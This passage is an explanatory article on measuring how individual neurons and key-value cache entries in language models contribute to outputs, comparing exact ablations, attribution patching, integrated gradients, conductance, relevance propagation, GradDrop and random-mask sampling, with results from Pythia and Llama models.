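# Finding which neurons and cache entries drive a language model's output, and how many samples the estimates need

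## What the scores are meant to measure

Attribution methods give each internal part of a language model an attribution score, which estimates how much that part contributes to a given output. Researchers use the scores to find the few parts that matter for one behaviour, such as recalling the country a city lies in, so that they can study those parts, edit them or switch them off. The neurons in the model's feed-forward layers are especially numerous, as are the entries of its key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token in the text so far. There are far too many neurons and cache entries to measure each one's effect by removing it and running the model again, and most of the disagreement in the field concerns what to do instead.

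### Tokens, neurons and cache entries

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt, it returns a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, according to the configuration in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025), so it produces that many logits at each step.

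Between prompt and logits lies a stack of layers. At every token position the model carries a vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds to that vector twice. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, writes the layer as

x_next = x + Attn(LN(x)) + FFN(LN(h)),

where LN rescales a vector to a standard size and h is the stream after the attention block has made its addition. Attention moves information between token positions. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately.

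A neuron is one hidden unit of the MLP, with an input vector w and an output vector c that are fixed across prompts. It computes an activation φ(w · z) from the incoming vector z, where φ is a nonlinear function, and adds that number times c to the residual stream. A neuron can therefore change the stream only along the direction of c, and the prompt determines the size and sign of the change. (Llama's MLP also multiplies the activation by a second dot product, but the result is still one number times one fixed vector.) *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 32 layers of 14,336 neurons for the 8-billion-parameter model, or 458,752 in total. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 80 layers of 28,672 neurons for Llama-3.1-70B, or about 2.3 million. These totals count each neuron once, but a neuron has a separate activation at every token position,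 and a researcher may remove it at one position or at all of them.

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector at each position. It converts the dot products of the current query with the keys at this and all earlier positions into weights that sum to one, then outputs the weighted average of the value vectors. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the model stores them instead of recomputing them. A cache entry is the key and the value for one token position in one head. In the Llama 3 models, several query heads share a single key-value head, which makes the cache smaller. The 8-billion-parameter model has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads in each layer, so a prompt of 1,024 tokens produces 32 layers × 8 key-value heads × 1,024 positions = 262,144 entries. Each entry consists of a key of 128 numbers and a value of 128 numbers, whereas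 a neuron has a single number, and an entry influences the output only through the queries that attend to its position.

A forward pass is one run of the model from prompt to logits. A backward pass starts from a number computed from the logits and applies the chain rule back through the layers, which gives the derivative of that number with respect to every activation at once. Nanda's post *Attribution Patching*, which introduced a fast gradient method for finding which activations drive a model's output, estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass.

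### The effect of an ablation

To ablate a component is to overwrite its value during a forward pass and let everything after it recompute. The researcher first fixes a target T, the number whose change counts, for instance the log probability of the correct next token. For a set S of components and a prompt x, the effect is

E(S) = T(x) − T(x with S ablated).

A positive effect means the components supported the output, and a negative effect means they counteracted it. The same formula gives the effect of a single component when S contains only that component. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, defines contribution this way and then takes the absolute value to find the components that matter in either direction.

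Later layers recompute, so E is a total effect that includes their responses. The direct effect counts only what the component adds to the logits through the final residual stream. Kramár and colleagues point out that the two often differ. When a later component compensates for the change, the total effect shrinks but the direct effect does not. The direct effect also takes little compute to calculate for every component. But it is zero for any neuron at a position other than the last, however much the answer depends on that neuron, so it misses contributions made through later layers.

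The definition doesn't specify the target, and the choice affects the scores. Take the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the correct continuation is "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Components that merely raise the logits of names in general cancel out of this difference, but they can still raise the log probability of "Mary". The difference also moves when only the wrong answer's logit changes, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately. Raw probability is the most misleading of the common targets. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and a neuron adds 2 to the logit gap in favour of the right one. If the gap was −1 without the neuron, the probability of the right token rises from 27 to 73 percent. If the gap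 was 4, the probability rises from 98.2 to 99.8 percent. The neuron changes the gap by the same amount in both cases, but its effect on probability differs by a factor of about thirty.

A component's score also depends on what replaces its output. The simplest ablation sets the output to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) objects that there is no reason to treat zero as a neutral value for the model. Mean ablation instead substitutes the component's average output over some set of prompts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference for attention heads by splitting a head's output into its average and a deviation that depends on the prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. A component that contributes the same large constant on every prompt therefore scores high under zero ablation and zero under mean ablation.

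How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1 percent of units most responsive to grammatical contrasts, once with zeros and once with means, and compared the resulting drops in accuracy. The drops correlated at 0.988 or above in five models, including Llama and Mistral, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Mean activations in the five models were close to zero, so the two ablations were nearly the same operation, but GPT-2's means were often not close to zero. Mean ablation reduced accuracy by 7.88 percent on average for the selected units and by 5.82 percent for randomly chosen units, so the drop from ablating selected units is hard to interpret without a random comparison.

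A third option is to copy in the value that the component takes on a reference prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Louvre is in" as the reference for "The Colosseum is in". The two prompts share a language and a sentence form, so replacing activations from one with those from the other identifies the components that handle the landmark. If the reference were an Italian version of the first prompt, the replacement would identify the components that handle language. The measured effect always depends on how the two prompts differ, and a component that treats both alike scores zero even if the model could not answer without it. Every neuron activation and cache entry before the first word that differs is certain to score zero, because activations depend only on the current and earlier tokens and are therefore identical in the two runs.

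A score can come from a single pair of prompts or from an average over many. Nanda found a single pair noisy. In the example with John and Mary, GPT-2 Small has a bias of about 1 towards "John", a third of the total logit difference of 3, and it cancels only when the researcher also runs the prompts with the names swapped. Averaging over many prompts removes biases like this, but it can also hide components that matter on only some prompts. Kramár and colleagues observed a few components that respond only to one particular name, and these nearly disappear in the average. Effects of opposite sign also cancel. A component with an effect of +2 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half averages to zero, or to 2 if the researcher takes absolute values first.

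### Two neurons that back each other up

Even with target, replacement value and prompt all settled, the effect of a single component may not be what anyone means by its contribution. Consider two neurons with activations a and b, and let the target be

f(a, b) = a + b − ab.

Suppose the target is a + b − ab, where a and b are the activations of two neurons. Both activations are 1, so the target is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Ablating a neuron sets its activation to 0. If only one neuron is ablated, the target is still 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so each neuron on its own has an effect of 0. If both are ablated, the target falls to 0, so the pair has an effect of 1. The function behaves like a logical OR, since either neuron is enough to keep the target at 1. The interaction is the difference between the joint effect, 1, and the sum of the single effects, 0, and it comes from the term −ab.

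Neuron a's contribution depends on the question. It is 0 if the question is whether the output would survive the loss of a. It is 1 if the question is whether a can produce the output unaided, because restoring a alone when both neurons are off raises the target from 0 to 1. The Shapley value gives ½ because it averages over the orders in which the neurons could be added, so the two interchangeable neurons share their joint contribution of 1 equally. Someone who wants to delete one neuron to make the model smaller needs the first answer, 0. Suppressing the behaviour requires knowing that a and b both matter, and a list of single effects would leave out both.

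Heimersheim and Nanda describe the first two answers as tests of necessity and sufficiency, and show that neither is safer in general. If the target were ab, a logical AND, the results would be reversed. Ablating either neuron would take the target from 1 to 0, while restoring either one alone would leave it at 0. The two single-ablation effects would then sum to 2, although ablating both neurons changes the target by only 1. Single-ablation effects add up correctly when the target is a sum of the components, as in a + b.

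Philosophers call the OR case overdetermination. Under the counterfactual account of causation, which goes back to Hume and David Lewis, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability researchers have adopted this account without much reflection, along with its known defect of missing causes whenever several are present and each would have been enough on its own.

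The clearest cases of such pairs in real models come from attention heads. In GPT-2 Small, when researchers ablate one of the heads that copy the correct name to the output, other heads that had been doing little take over part of the job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this compensation offset about 0.7 of the loss, so the ablated component appeared to have only 0.3 of its original effect. The backup is therefore usually partial, and single ablations would understate such components more often than they miss them entirely. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for AND, OR and additive combinations among the edges of GPT-2 Small (the connections between heads and MLP blocks). Removing one edge of an OR combination changed the output little. This follows partly from their definition, because they classed an edge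 as OR when a search based on restoring components found it and a search based on removing them did not. The edges in an OR combination also came almost exclusively from heads with the same function, which is stronger evidence that they are true backups. Neither result concerns single neurons.

Oskin's results show that reasonable definitions of which neurons matter can give very different counts. For one prediction by a small model with the GPT-2 architecture, 53 components (MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads) account for 90 percent of the net direct contribution to the logit. Removing a particular 13 components changes the answer, while removing 13 at random does not. Keeping only 8 and setting every other component at that position to zero still produces the same token, although the earlier positions are left unchanged and the 8 can use whatever the model has stored there.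 The count of 53 depends on using the net contribution, in which positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. The same kind of calculation for 90 percent of the sum of absolute values gives between three thousand and two hundred thousand components across the models Oskin tested.

### The cost of measuring everything

Measuring each single effect takes one forward pass, in addition to a single pass that computes the target for the intact model. This is manageable for attention heads. BERT, an early language model, has 144 of them, and *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a 2019 study that tested every one and found that most contributed little.

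Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes (neurons at particular token positions) for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model. The count follows from the architecture. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) lists 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers for Chinchilla. The MLP layers in this family of models are typically four times as wide as the stream, as the table in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows for the smaller models. That gives 80 layers × 32,768 neurons per layer × 1,024 tokens, or 2.68 billion nodes.

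Running one forward pass for each ablation would process about 2.7 trillion tokens. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Training also needs a backward pass for every token, which on Nanda's estimate triples the computation, so the exhaustive measurement would take roughly two thirds as much computation as training the model. It would give the effect of each ablation on its own, for one prompt and one target. Reusing the layers and positions that an ablation leaves unchanged could perhaps cut the computation to a quarter, but averaging over a hundred prompts would then multiply it by a hundred.

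The 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 262,144 cache entries, compared with about 470 million neuron nodes at the same prompt length. The cache entries need one forward pass each per prompt. That takes a lot of compute, but a determined laboratory could do it, at least for a handful of prompts.

The two-neuron example shows that single effects are insufficient. Finding every pair of cache entries that back each other up would require ablating all of the roughly 34 billion pairs. Backup may also involve three components or thirty. Because components need not combine additively, *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) puts the requirement for a complete causal account at 2^n forward passes for n components, one for every subset. Ten components need 1,024 passes and fifty need about 10^15. For 262,144 cache entries, the number of passes has nearly 79,000 digits. No increase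 in computing power will make that feasible, so every usable score is an estimate that assumes something about how the components combine.

Researchers use three main methods to make the estimate. Some use gradients. They run a single backward pass to find how sensitive the target is to each component, then multiply that sensitivity by the change an ablation would make to the component's value. Others run real ablations on many randomly chosen components at a time and estimate each component's share of the effect from averages over many draws. A third group trains a mask, a list of which components to keep and which to ablate, until the remaining components reproduce the model's behaviour.

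## The case for gradients

Supporters of gradient methods favor them because they take little compute. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects of all components at once, whereas measuring the effects exactly would take billions of passes for the neurons of a large model. Rough estimates are enough if they rank the components that matter near the top, because the researcher can then ablate the first few hundred or thousand to measure their actual effects and discard those that have none.

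Nanda proposed the method as a quick way to generate hypotheses for slower, more rigorous experiments to check. Kramár and colleagues made the check part of the procedure and called it verification. Verification takes only one forward pass to reject a component that has a high score but no real effect, but it misses a component that has a large effect if its score puts it too far down the list for anyone to ablate. The case for gradients therefore depends mostly on how often such false negatives occur.

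### One derivative for every component

Let h be a neuron's activation on the prompt and h_ref the value that an ablation would put in its place. Write T(v) for the target when the neuron's activation is overwritten with v and everything after it recomputes. The effect of the ablation is then E = T(h) − T(h_ref). Taylor's theorem expands the second term around h:

T(h_ref) = T(h) + (h_ref − h) · T′(h) + ½ (h_ref − h)² · T″(ξ),

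where ξ lies somewhere between h and h_ref. Dropping the last term and rearranging gives

E ≈ (h − h_ref) · ∂T/∂h.

This estimate is called attribution patching. The first factor is how far the ablation moves the activation, and the second is how the target responds to a very small move. Under zero ablation, h_ref is 0, so the score becomes the activation times the gradient. For a key or value vector in the cache, both factors are vectors and the score is their dot product.

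One forward pass on the prompt gives h, another on the reference prompt gives h_ref, and a backward pass gives the derivatives. Each neuron's score then takes one subtraction and one multiplication. Nanda estimates that the whole procedure takes roughly as much compute as four forward passes. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so exactly ablating each head at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as many. Doing the same for its 307,200 neurons would take nearly eight million times as many. Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since a sensible researcher would first ablate each head at all positions together, then test individual positions only for the heads that matter.

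Nanda's version computes the gradient on the reference prompt and estimates the effect of restoring a component, while Kramár and colleagues compute it on the original prompt and estimate the effect of removing one. In the example of the two backup neurons, where the target is a + b − ab, the derivative with respect to a is 1 − b, which is 0 with both neurons on and 1 with both off. Both values give the exact effect of changing a alone, because the target is linear in a when b is fixed. Verification by single ablation would therefore confirm the plain gradient's score of 0. The score misses backup because the quantity it estimates, the effect of a single ablation, misses it too.

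Linearity also makes the scores additive within a layer. The score of an MLP block is the sum of its neurons' scores, and a neuron's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position. Nanda points out that scores from different layers do not add up this way, because a change in layer 7 also alters the activations in layer 8. For the same reason, he considers the method badly suited to studying how several components work together.

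### Why a slope may not predict an ablation

The main objection to gradients is that a derivative describes the effect of very small changes, and an ablation is often a large change. Suppose only two next tokens are possible and the target is the log probability of the right one. The right token's logit is 6 higher than the other's, and a single neuron contributes 8 to that gap. Without the neuron, the gap is −2, the model prefers the wrong token, and the log probability falls by 2.12. But at a gap of 6, the right token already has a probability of 99.75 percent, so the log probability hardly responds to small changes in the gap. Its slope there is 0.0025, so the gradient estimate of the fall is 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02, about a hundred times too small.

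This error does less harm than its size suggests, because the flat slope multiplies every component's score on a prompt by the same small number and so leaves their order unchanged. It distorts the ranking only when the researcher averages over prompts, because prompts on which the model is confident then contribute very little to the average. Using the difference of the two logits as the target removes the error, and the gradient estimate is then exactly 8. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that a logit difference might favour gradient methods, but they ran their main tests on log probability, so their results don't depend on the easier target.

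Flat regions inside the network are more serious, because they affect some components and not others. A neuron's activation function is nearly flat for strongly negative inputs. If the neuron is off on the prompt but on in the reference run, the derivative with respect to its input is close to zero and the neuron seems irrelevant. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by taking the derivative with respect to the activation itself. The activation multiplies a fixed output vector, so the neuron's own contribution to the residual stream is linear in the activation, and any nonlinearity comes from later layers. Keys and queries feed directly into the attention softmax, which also has flat regions, so they need a separate correction.

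The most general reply is that changing one neuron changes the model only slightly. The term that the gradient approximation drops grows with the square of the change, so if the curvature stays the same, halving the change cuts the error to a quarter. Nanda found the approximation decent for the outputs of single heads and bad for the whole residual stream. Kramár and colleagues similarly recommend gradients for neurons and heads, and suggest considering real ablations for whole layers, which are few enough to test directly. The reply is reasonable for a typical neuron, but researchers hope to find neurons with unusually large effects, for which the approximation has the least support.

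### Averaging the slope along a path

Integrated gradients meet the objection by measuring the slope at many points between the reference state and the actual one. All components move together from their reference values to their actual values, and α records how far they have gone, from 0 to 1. The score of component i is

IG(i) = (h_i − h_i,ref) · ∫₀¹ (∂T/∂h_i at point α) dα.

In practice, an average over m points approximates the integral, which takes m forward and backward passes instead of one. In the log-probability example, the average slope over gaps from −2 to 6 is about 0.27, and multiplying it by the change in the gap, 8, gives the true effect of 2.12.

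For the two backup neurons, the path is a = b = α. The slope with respect to a is 1 − α, which averages to ½, so each neuron scores 0.5, where the plain gradient gave 0. The two scores add up to 1, the effect of ablating both neurons. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores of all the components that move along the path always sum to the total change in the target. Each neuron's Shapley value is also 0.5. The two methods agree whenever the target is linear in each component separately, as it is here, but they can differ when the target is curved in any one component.

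Integrated gradients therefore measure something different from single ablation, which complicates verification. A researcher who ablated the two neurons one at a time would find no effect and discard both, so the researcher has to ablate them together. The intermediate states are also artificial. The vector halfway between the embeddings of "Barcelona" and "Beijing" does not represent any word, and the slopes there may not resemble those on any real text.

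Another difficulty arises because researchers often interpolate the model's input and let the internal activations follow. An activation need not move at a steady rate. It may stay near its reference value for most of the path and change suddenly at the end. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that the score should take account of this, and use an older quantity called conductance. If g_k is the derivative of the target at step k and h_k the activation there, the two scores over K steps are

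integrated gradients: (h_K − h_0) · (g_0 + g_1 + … + g_(K−1)) / K

conductance: g_0 (h_1 − h_0) + g_1 (h_2 − h_1) + … + g_(K−1) (h_K − h_(K−1)).

Integrated gradients weight every slope equally, while conductance weights each slope by how far the activation moves during that step. As the number of steps grows, conductance approaches the integral ∫ (∂T/∂h) dh.

The difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose the target is the sum of two separate parts, u + 0.9(2v − v²), where u and v are activations that both go from 0 to 1. Returning u to 0 lowers the target by 1, and returning v to 0 lowers it by 0.9, so u matters more. If u = α and v = α², v rises slowly at first and spends much of the path near 0, where the target is steepest in v. Integrated gradients therefore give u a score of 1 and v a score of 1.2, while conductance gives the exact effects, 1 and 0.9. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance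 always ranks such additive parts correctly and that integrated gradients do not always do so. Conductance needs no extra passes, since the runs that supply the slopes also supply the activations.

The theorem covers targets that are sums of separate branches. The residual stream is a sum, but later layers combine its parts in ways that are not, and the theorem doesn't cover those. Wu and colleagues ran their experiments on edges, so the advantage for neurons is so far theoretical. Interpolating the activations of one layer directly would make the two scores equal, because the activations would then change at a constant rate, but each layer would need its own set of passes.

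### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) keeps the single backward pass but replaces the derivative. It treats the target as an amount to be shared out, and passes each unit's share R_j back to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

R_i = Σ_j [a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj] · R_j,

where a_i is the activation of input i and w_ij its weight into unit j. Apart from bias terms, the total stays the same from layer to layer.

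LRP has separate rules for nonlinear operations. For an activation function φ, it replaces the tangent slope φ′(z) with the ratio φ(z)/z, the slope of the line from the origin to the current point. Tanh levels off, so at z = 3 its tangent slope is only 0.01, but the ratio is 0.33, and a saturated unit still passes relevance back. When two quantities are multiplied together, as in Llama's MLP, a common rule gives each half of the relevance. Plain gradients would credit each factor with the full product and count it twice. Layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a number that another rule treats as a constant.

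Relevance patching (RelP) puts the resulting coefficient ρ into the formula for attribution patching, where the derivative used to be:

RelP score = (h − h_ref) · ρ.

For the two backup neurons, the halving rule changes the coefficient of a from 1 − b to 1 − b/2, which equals ½ when both are on. RelP thus gives each neuron 0.5, the same as integrated gradients, with one backward pass. But this agreement comes from the rule for products, and RelP's rules are conventions. RelP has no error term for estimating how far a score may be from the effect of a real ablation.

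Kramár and colleagues analysed the geometry of the normalisation rule, which holds the divisor constant, for a simple model that only normalises its input. In that model, the rule reduces the error when an ablation replaces the whole vector with one of similar length pointing more than 60 degrees away. It mostly increases the error when the new vector is close to the old one, as it usually is when a single neuron changes. This analysis suggests that the rule suits ablating a whole residual stream better than ablating a neuron, although Kramár and colleagues did not test this experimentally.

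There is some evidence that RelP works on neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that used RelP to find the neurons behind subject–verb agreement. The sets of neurons it found were about as small and as faithful as sets of features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations into more interpretable parts. This supports using neurons as a unit of analysis, but it does not show that RelP ranks them better than a plain gradient would.

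### The comparison on Pythia models

The most direct test of gradient scores against exact neuron effects is still the one Kramár and colleagues published in 2024. They ablated neurons to get the true ranking, using Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One test used a prompt that gave the city Barcelona and asked for its country, with Beijing and China as the reference. A second used a pair of unrelated passages of ordinary text, and a third used 100 pairs in which the model had to choose between "a" and "an".

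They measured the total number of forward passes each method needed for verified recall. A method first uses some passes to compute its scores. The researcher then ablates neurons one at a time, in ranked order, until the K neurons with the largest true effects have all been ablated. A perfect ranking that took no passes to compute would need exactly K.

Attribution patching competed with four methods that use only real ablations:

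- **Iterative:** ablate single neurons in random order. With many prompts, test each neuron on a few of them first and pursue the promising ones.
- **Subsampling:** ablate random sets containing 1 or 3 percent of the neurons, then compare the average effect of the sets that include a given neuron with the average effect of those that do not.
- **Blocks:** divide the neurons at random into groups of between 2 and 250, ablate each group, and test individual members starting with the groups that had the largest effects.
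- **Hierarchical:** nest the groups inside larger groups, and split the most promising ones into three at each level.

The last three work well only if a group's effect is close to the sum of its members' effects.

Attribution patching needed less compute than all four other methods across the prompts and model sizes. It was only somewhat less effective on the pair of unrelated passages, where the replacement values change almost everything about the context, so its success did not require carefully matched prompts. It missed few neurons, and most of the extra compute needed to find them disappeared when Kramár and colleagues asked for 90 percent of the top neurons instead of all of them. The comparison also gave the other methods an advantage, because subsampling, blocks and the hierarchical method each ran with the setting that required the least compute.

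The result supports using gradients as a filter, but it is weaker evidence that the scores themselves are accurate. Kramár and colleagues compared ranks without checking how close the estimated effects came to the true ones, and they did not count false positives because verification removes them. They tested a handful of prompts on one model family and did not include integrated gradients, RelP or learned masks in the comparison. In a separate test on attention components, the gradient ranking became notably worse when they restored components on the reference prompt instead of removing them from the original one, and they had no satisfactory explanation for this.

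### Effects that cancel

Most of the serious misses among neurons seem to come from cancellation between a neuron's direct effect and the response of later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the response contributes −9, so the total effect is 1. If curvature causes a 10 percent error in the gradient estimate of the response, making it −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1. This is ten times too small, so the neuron drops far down the list.

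Kramár and colleagues propose a remedy called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, and each time sets to zero the gradient that flows through that layer's addition to the residual stream. If the −9.9 came through a single later layer, the pass that drops this layer gives a score of 10, since nothing is left to cancel the direct effect. The final score combines all L passes:

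GradDrop score = 1/(L−1) · Σ_ℓ |(h − h_ref) · (∂T/∂h with layer ℓ dropped)|.

The divisor is L − 1 because dropping the neuron's own layer always gives zero. In a model with 32 layers, the example neuron would score 10 once, 0 once and 0.1 thirty times, which gives 13/31, or 0.42. That is less than half the true effect but four times the plain score, and it may rank the neuron high enough to be verified. A neuron whose routes do not cancel keeps roughly the same score if only a few later layers respond to it.

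GradDrop requires one backward pass per layer. Reusing intermediate results cuts the number of passes roughly in half, to (L+1)/2 for L layers. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, a 32-layer model needs the equivalent of 64 forward passes without this reuse and 33 with it. That much compute is minor for a researcher who plans to verify a thousand neurons but considerable for one who wants only the top ten.

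On the prompt about Barcelona, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three neurons that the plain gradient had most underrated in the 12-billion-parameter model. To test whether cancellation explained the low ranks, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. A large ratio means that later layers cancel much of the direct effect. Two of the three neurons had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation that lowered its score must have been between two indirect routes, which GradDrop can also separate.

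Cancellation tends to depend on the pair of prompts, so averaging over many pairs reduces the benefit of GradDrop. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend GradDrop for single pairs and plain attribution patching for neurons scored over a set of prompts. They also ablate random subsets of the low-scoring components to put a statistical bound on the effect of any important ones the method missed.

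### Newer tests on Llama models

Shilov and colleagues ran the largest recent test of gradient scores on neurons, using Llama-3.1-8B. They wanted to find groups of neurons that work together across many prompts. For each prompt, they scored every neuron at the last token by the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the log probability of the model's top prediction. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer, linked neurons that appeared together unusually often, and split the network of links into groups.

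They then tested the groups with real ablations on a set of layers, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. A group explains a prompt if three conditions hold. Setting the group to zero must change the next-token distribution by at least 0.7, and so must setting all neurons in those layers to zero. Keeping the group while zeroing the other neurons must change it by at most 0.2. (A few neurons that score highly on more than a fifth of all prompts stay on in the last two tests.)

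Shilov and colleagues repeated the search with eight scoring rules to find out whether the score mattered. They built the groups from about a million prompts and tested them on 852,263. The table gives the percentage of prompts explained by the best 10,000 groups under each rule.

| Scoring rule | Prompts explained (%) |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction's log probability | 9.94 |
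| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04 |
| Activation × gradient of the log probability of the text's actual next token | 8.88 |
| Activation × gradient of the margin between the top two predictions | 8.74 |
| Gradient alone | 6.31 |
| Activation × length of the neuron's output vector | 2.74 |
| Activation alone | 2.72 |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53 |
| Comparison: groups with their neurons shuffled | 2.91 |

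Multiplying the activation by the gradient more than triples the number of explained prompts. A neuron's activation is therefore a poor guide to its importance, even after accounting for the size of its output vector. The gradient alone is also clearly worse than the product, as the Taylor formula predicts, because a large gradient has little effect if the ablation barely changes the activation.

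The activation rules' low scores look worse than they are when compared with the shuffled groups. Shilov and colleagues made the shuffled groups by exchanging neurons between groups that the best rule had found, so a gradient had still selected those neurons. The small differences among the top four rules also deserve some caution, because the tests measure changes in the model's own predictions and the winning rule uses the target closest to that. The percentages measure how useful a rule is for finding groups, not how accurately it estimates the effect of one neuron, and the eight rules did not include integrated gradients or RelP.

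A second check compared individual neurons. Earlier research had identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that carry out addition, by learning which directions in the layer's activity control the answer and selecting neurons that write along them. Shilov and colleagues ranked the layer's neurons by activation times gradient, averaged over 256 prompts. The top 40 included 17 of the 28 neurons for plain addition, 20 of 26 for questions about hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays. Forty neurons chosen at random from the layer's 14,336 would include, on average, fewer than one from any of these groups. The two methods have little in common, so the overlap is good evidence that both find something real, although the gradient ranking's top 40 left out 11 of the 28 addition neurons.

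One of the groups, which is relevant to the problem of backup, consists of six neurons that make the model favour words that begin with a vowel after "an". When the other MLP neurons in their layers are turned off, removing any one of the six barely changes the prediction, but removing all six changes it drastically. The gradient scores still led to the group, probably because a neuron only had to rank among the top five in its layer, so even a small score could be enough. Discarding every neuron that had little effect when removed alone would have lost these six.

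It is less clear whether integrated gradients improve on the plain gradient at this level of detail. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) used their software library CircuitKIT to compare the two in Llama-3.2-1B. The task was to complete sentences like the one about John and Mary. They kept the 70 percent of units with the highest scores and ablated the rest. On their scale, 1 means the remaining units reproduce the full model's logit difference, and 0 means they do no better than the full model does on the corrupted reference prompt.

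When the ablated units took their values from the reference prompt, the plain gradient reached 0.89 and integrated gradients 1.00. With those units set to zero instead, the plain gradient fell to −0.35. The logit difference went from 1.69 in the full model to −0.57, so the wrong name now had the higher logit. Integrated gradients stayed positive at 0.24 but lost about three quarters of the behaviour. Scoring took 147 seconds with integrated gradients and 77 with the plain gradient.

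Several features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about neurons. It was a single run with one random seed. The library also counts every output channel of every attention head as a neuron. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers of 8,192 MLP neurons, or 131,072 in total, so about 89 percent of the 1,179,648 units were attention channels. The zero-ablation test also differs from what the scores estimate, since both methods give a score of zero to any unit whose value is the same on the two prompts. Because of this mismatch, which affects both methods, the reversal is not simply an error in the gradient approximation.

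Other results from Seth and colleagues favour the plain gradient. In GPT-2 Small, with whole heads and MLP blocks as components, the plain gradient scored 0.88 under zero ablation and integrated gradients scored 0.70. A variant that replaces the straight path with one adapted to the model, to avoid flat regions, scored 0.22. They also used the scores to remove 30 percent of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, then tested it on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The model kept 87 percent of its original accuracy when they chose what to remove using plain gradients, 57 percent when they used integrated gradients and 52 percent when they chose at random. These were again single runs, but the gap is large, and it goes against the expectation that a better approximation along the path produces a better ranking for every use.

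## The case for sampling many ablations

A gradient score predicts the effect of an ablation, and the most direct way to check it is to perform the ablation. Supporters of sampling run the model with components switched off, so the measurement includes how later layers respond, however nonlinear the target is. They also ablate many components in each pass. If each pass ablates a random 1 percent of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, or about 4,600 neurons, then after 10,000 passes each neuron has been off about 100 times, each time with a different set of other neurons. Ablating the neurons one by one would take 458,752 passes and test each neuron only once.

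Joint ablations can also reveal backup neurons, which single ablations miss, because random masks sometimes switch off both a neuron and its backup. Sampling needs no derivative, so the target can be anything a researcher can compute from the model's output, including test-set accuracy, which changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.

Gradients still need far less compute than sampling, and on the Pythia models, finding the neurons with the largest single effects also took less compute with gradients. The case for sampling therefore depends mostly on whether it measures something better, which is hard to judge in general because the four main estimators measure different things.

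### Comparing averages over random masks

The simplest estimator, which Kramár and colleagues call subsampling, draws a new random mask for every pass. Each component has the same probability p of being off, independently of the others. The score of component i is then a difference of means:

D(i) = (average effect of the masks that ablate i) − (average effect of the masks that keep i).

Each mask also ablates thousands of other components, but these are equally common in both averages. If effects are additive, the effects of the other components cancel, and D(i) is on average the effect of ablating i alone.

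Kramár and colleagues also derive what happens when effects do not add up. Suppose the effect of a set is the sum of the single effects e_i, plus an interaction σ_ij for every pair in the set. The average score is then

D(i) = e_i + p · Σ_j σ_ij,

because each partner j is off with probability p whenever i is off. For the two backup neurons with target a + b − ab, the single effects are 0 and the interaction is 1, so each neuron scores p. A researcher who ablates 3 percent of the components at a time gets 0.03, and one who ablates half of them gets 0.5.

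D(i) measures how much the target falls when i is removed from a model that already lacks a random fraction p of its other components. When p is close to 0, this is the ordinary single effect. When p is close to 1, almost everything else is off, so D(i) measures what i can do on its own. The backup neurons score 0 and 1 at these extremes, matching the results of the necessity and sufficiency tests. Intermediate values of p combine the two tests, and the choice of p can change the ranking. For example, a third neuron with an independent effect of 0.1 ranks above the backup neurons at p = 0.03 and below them at p = 0.5.

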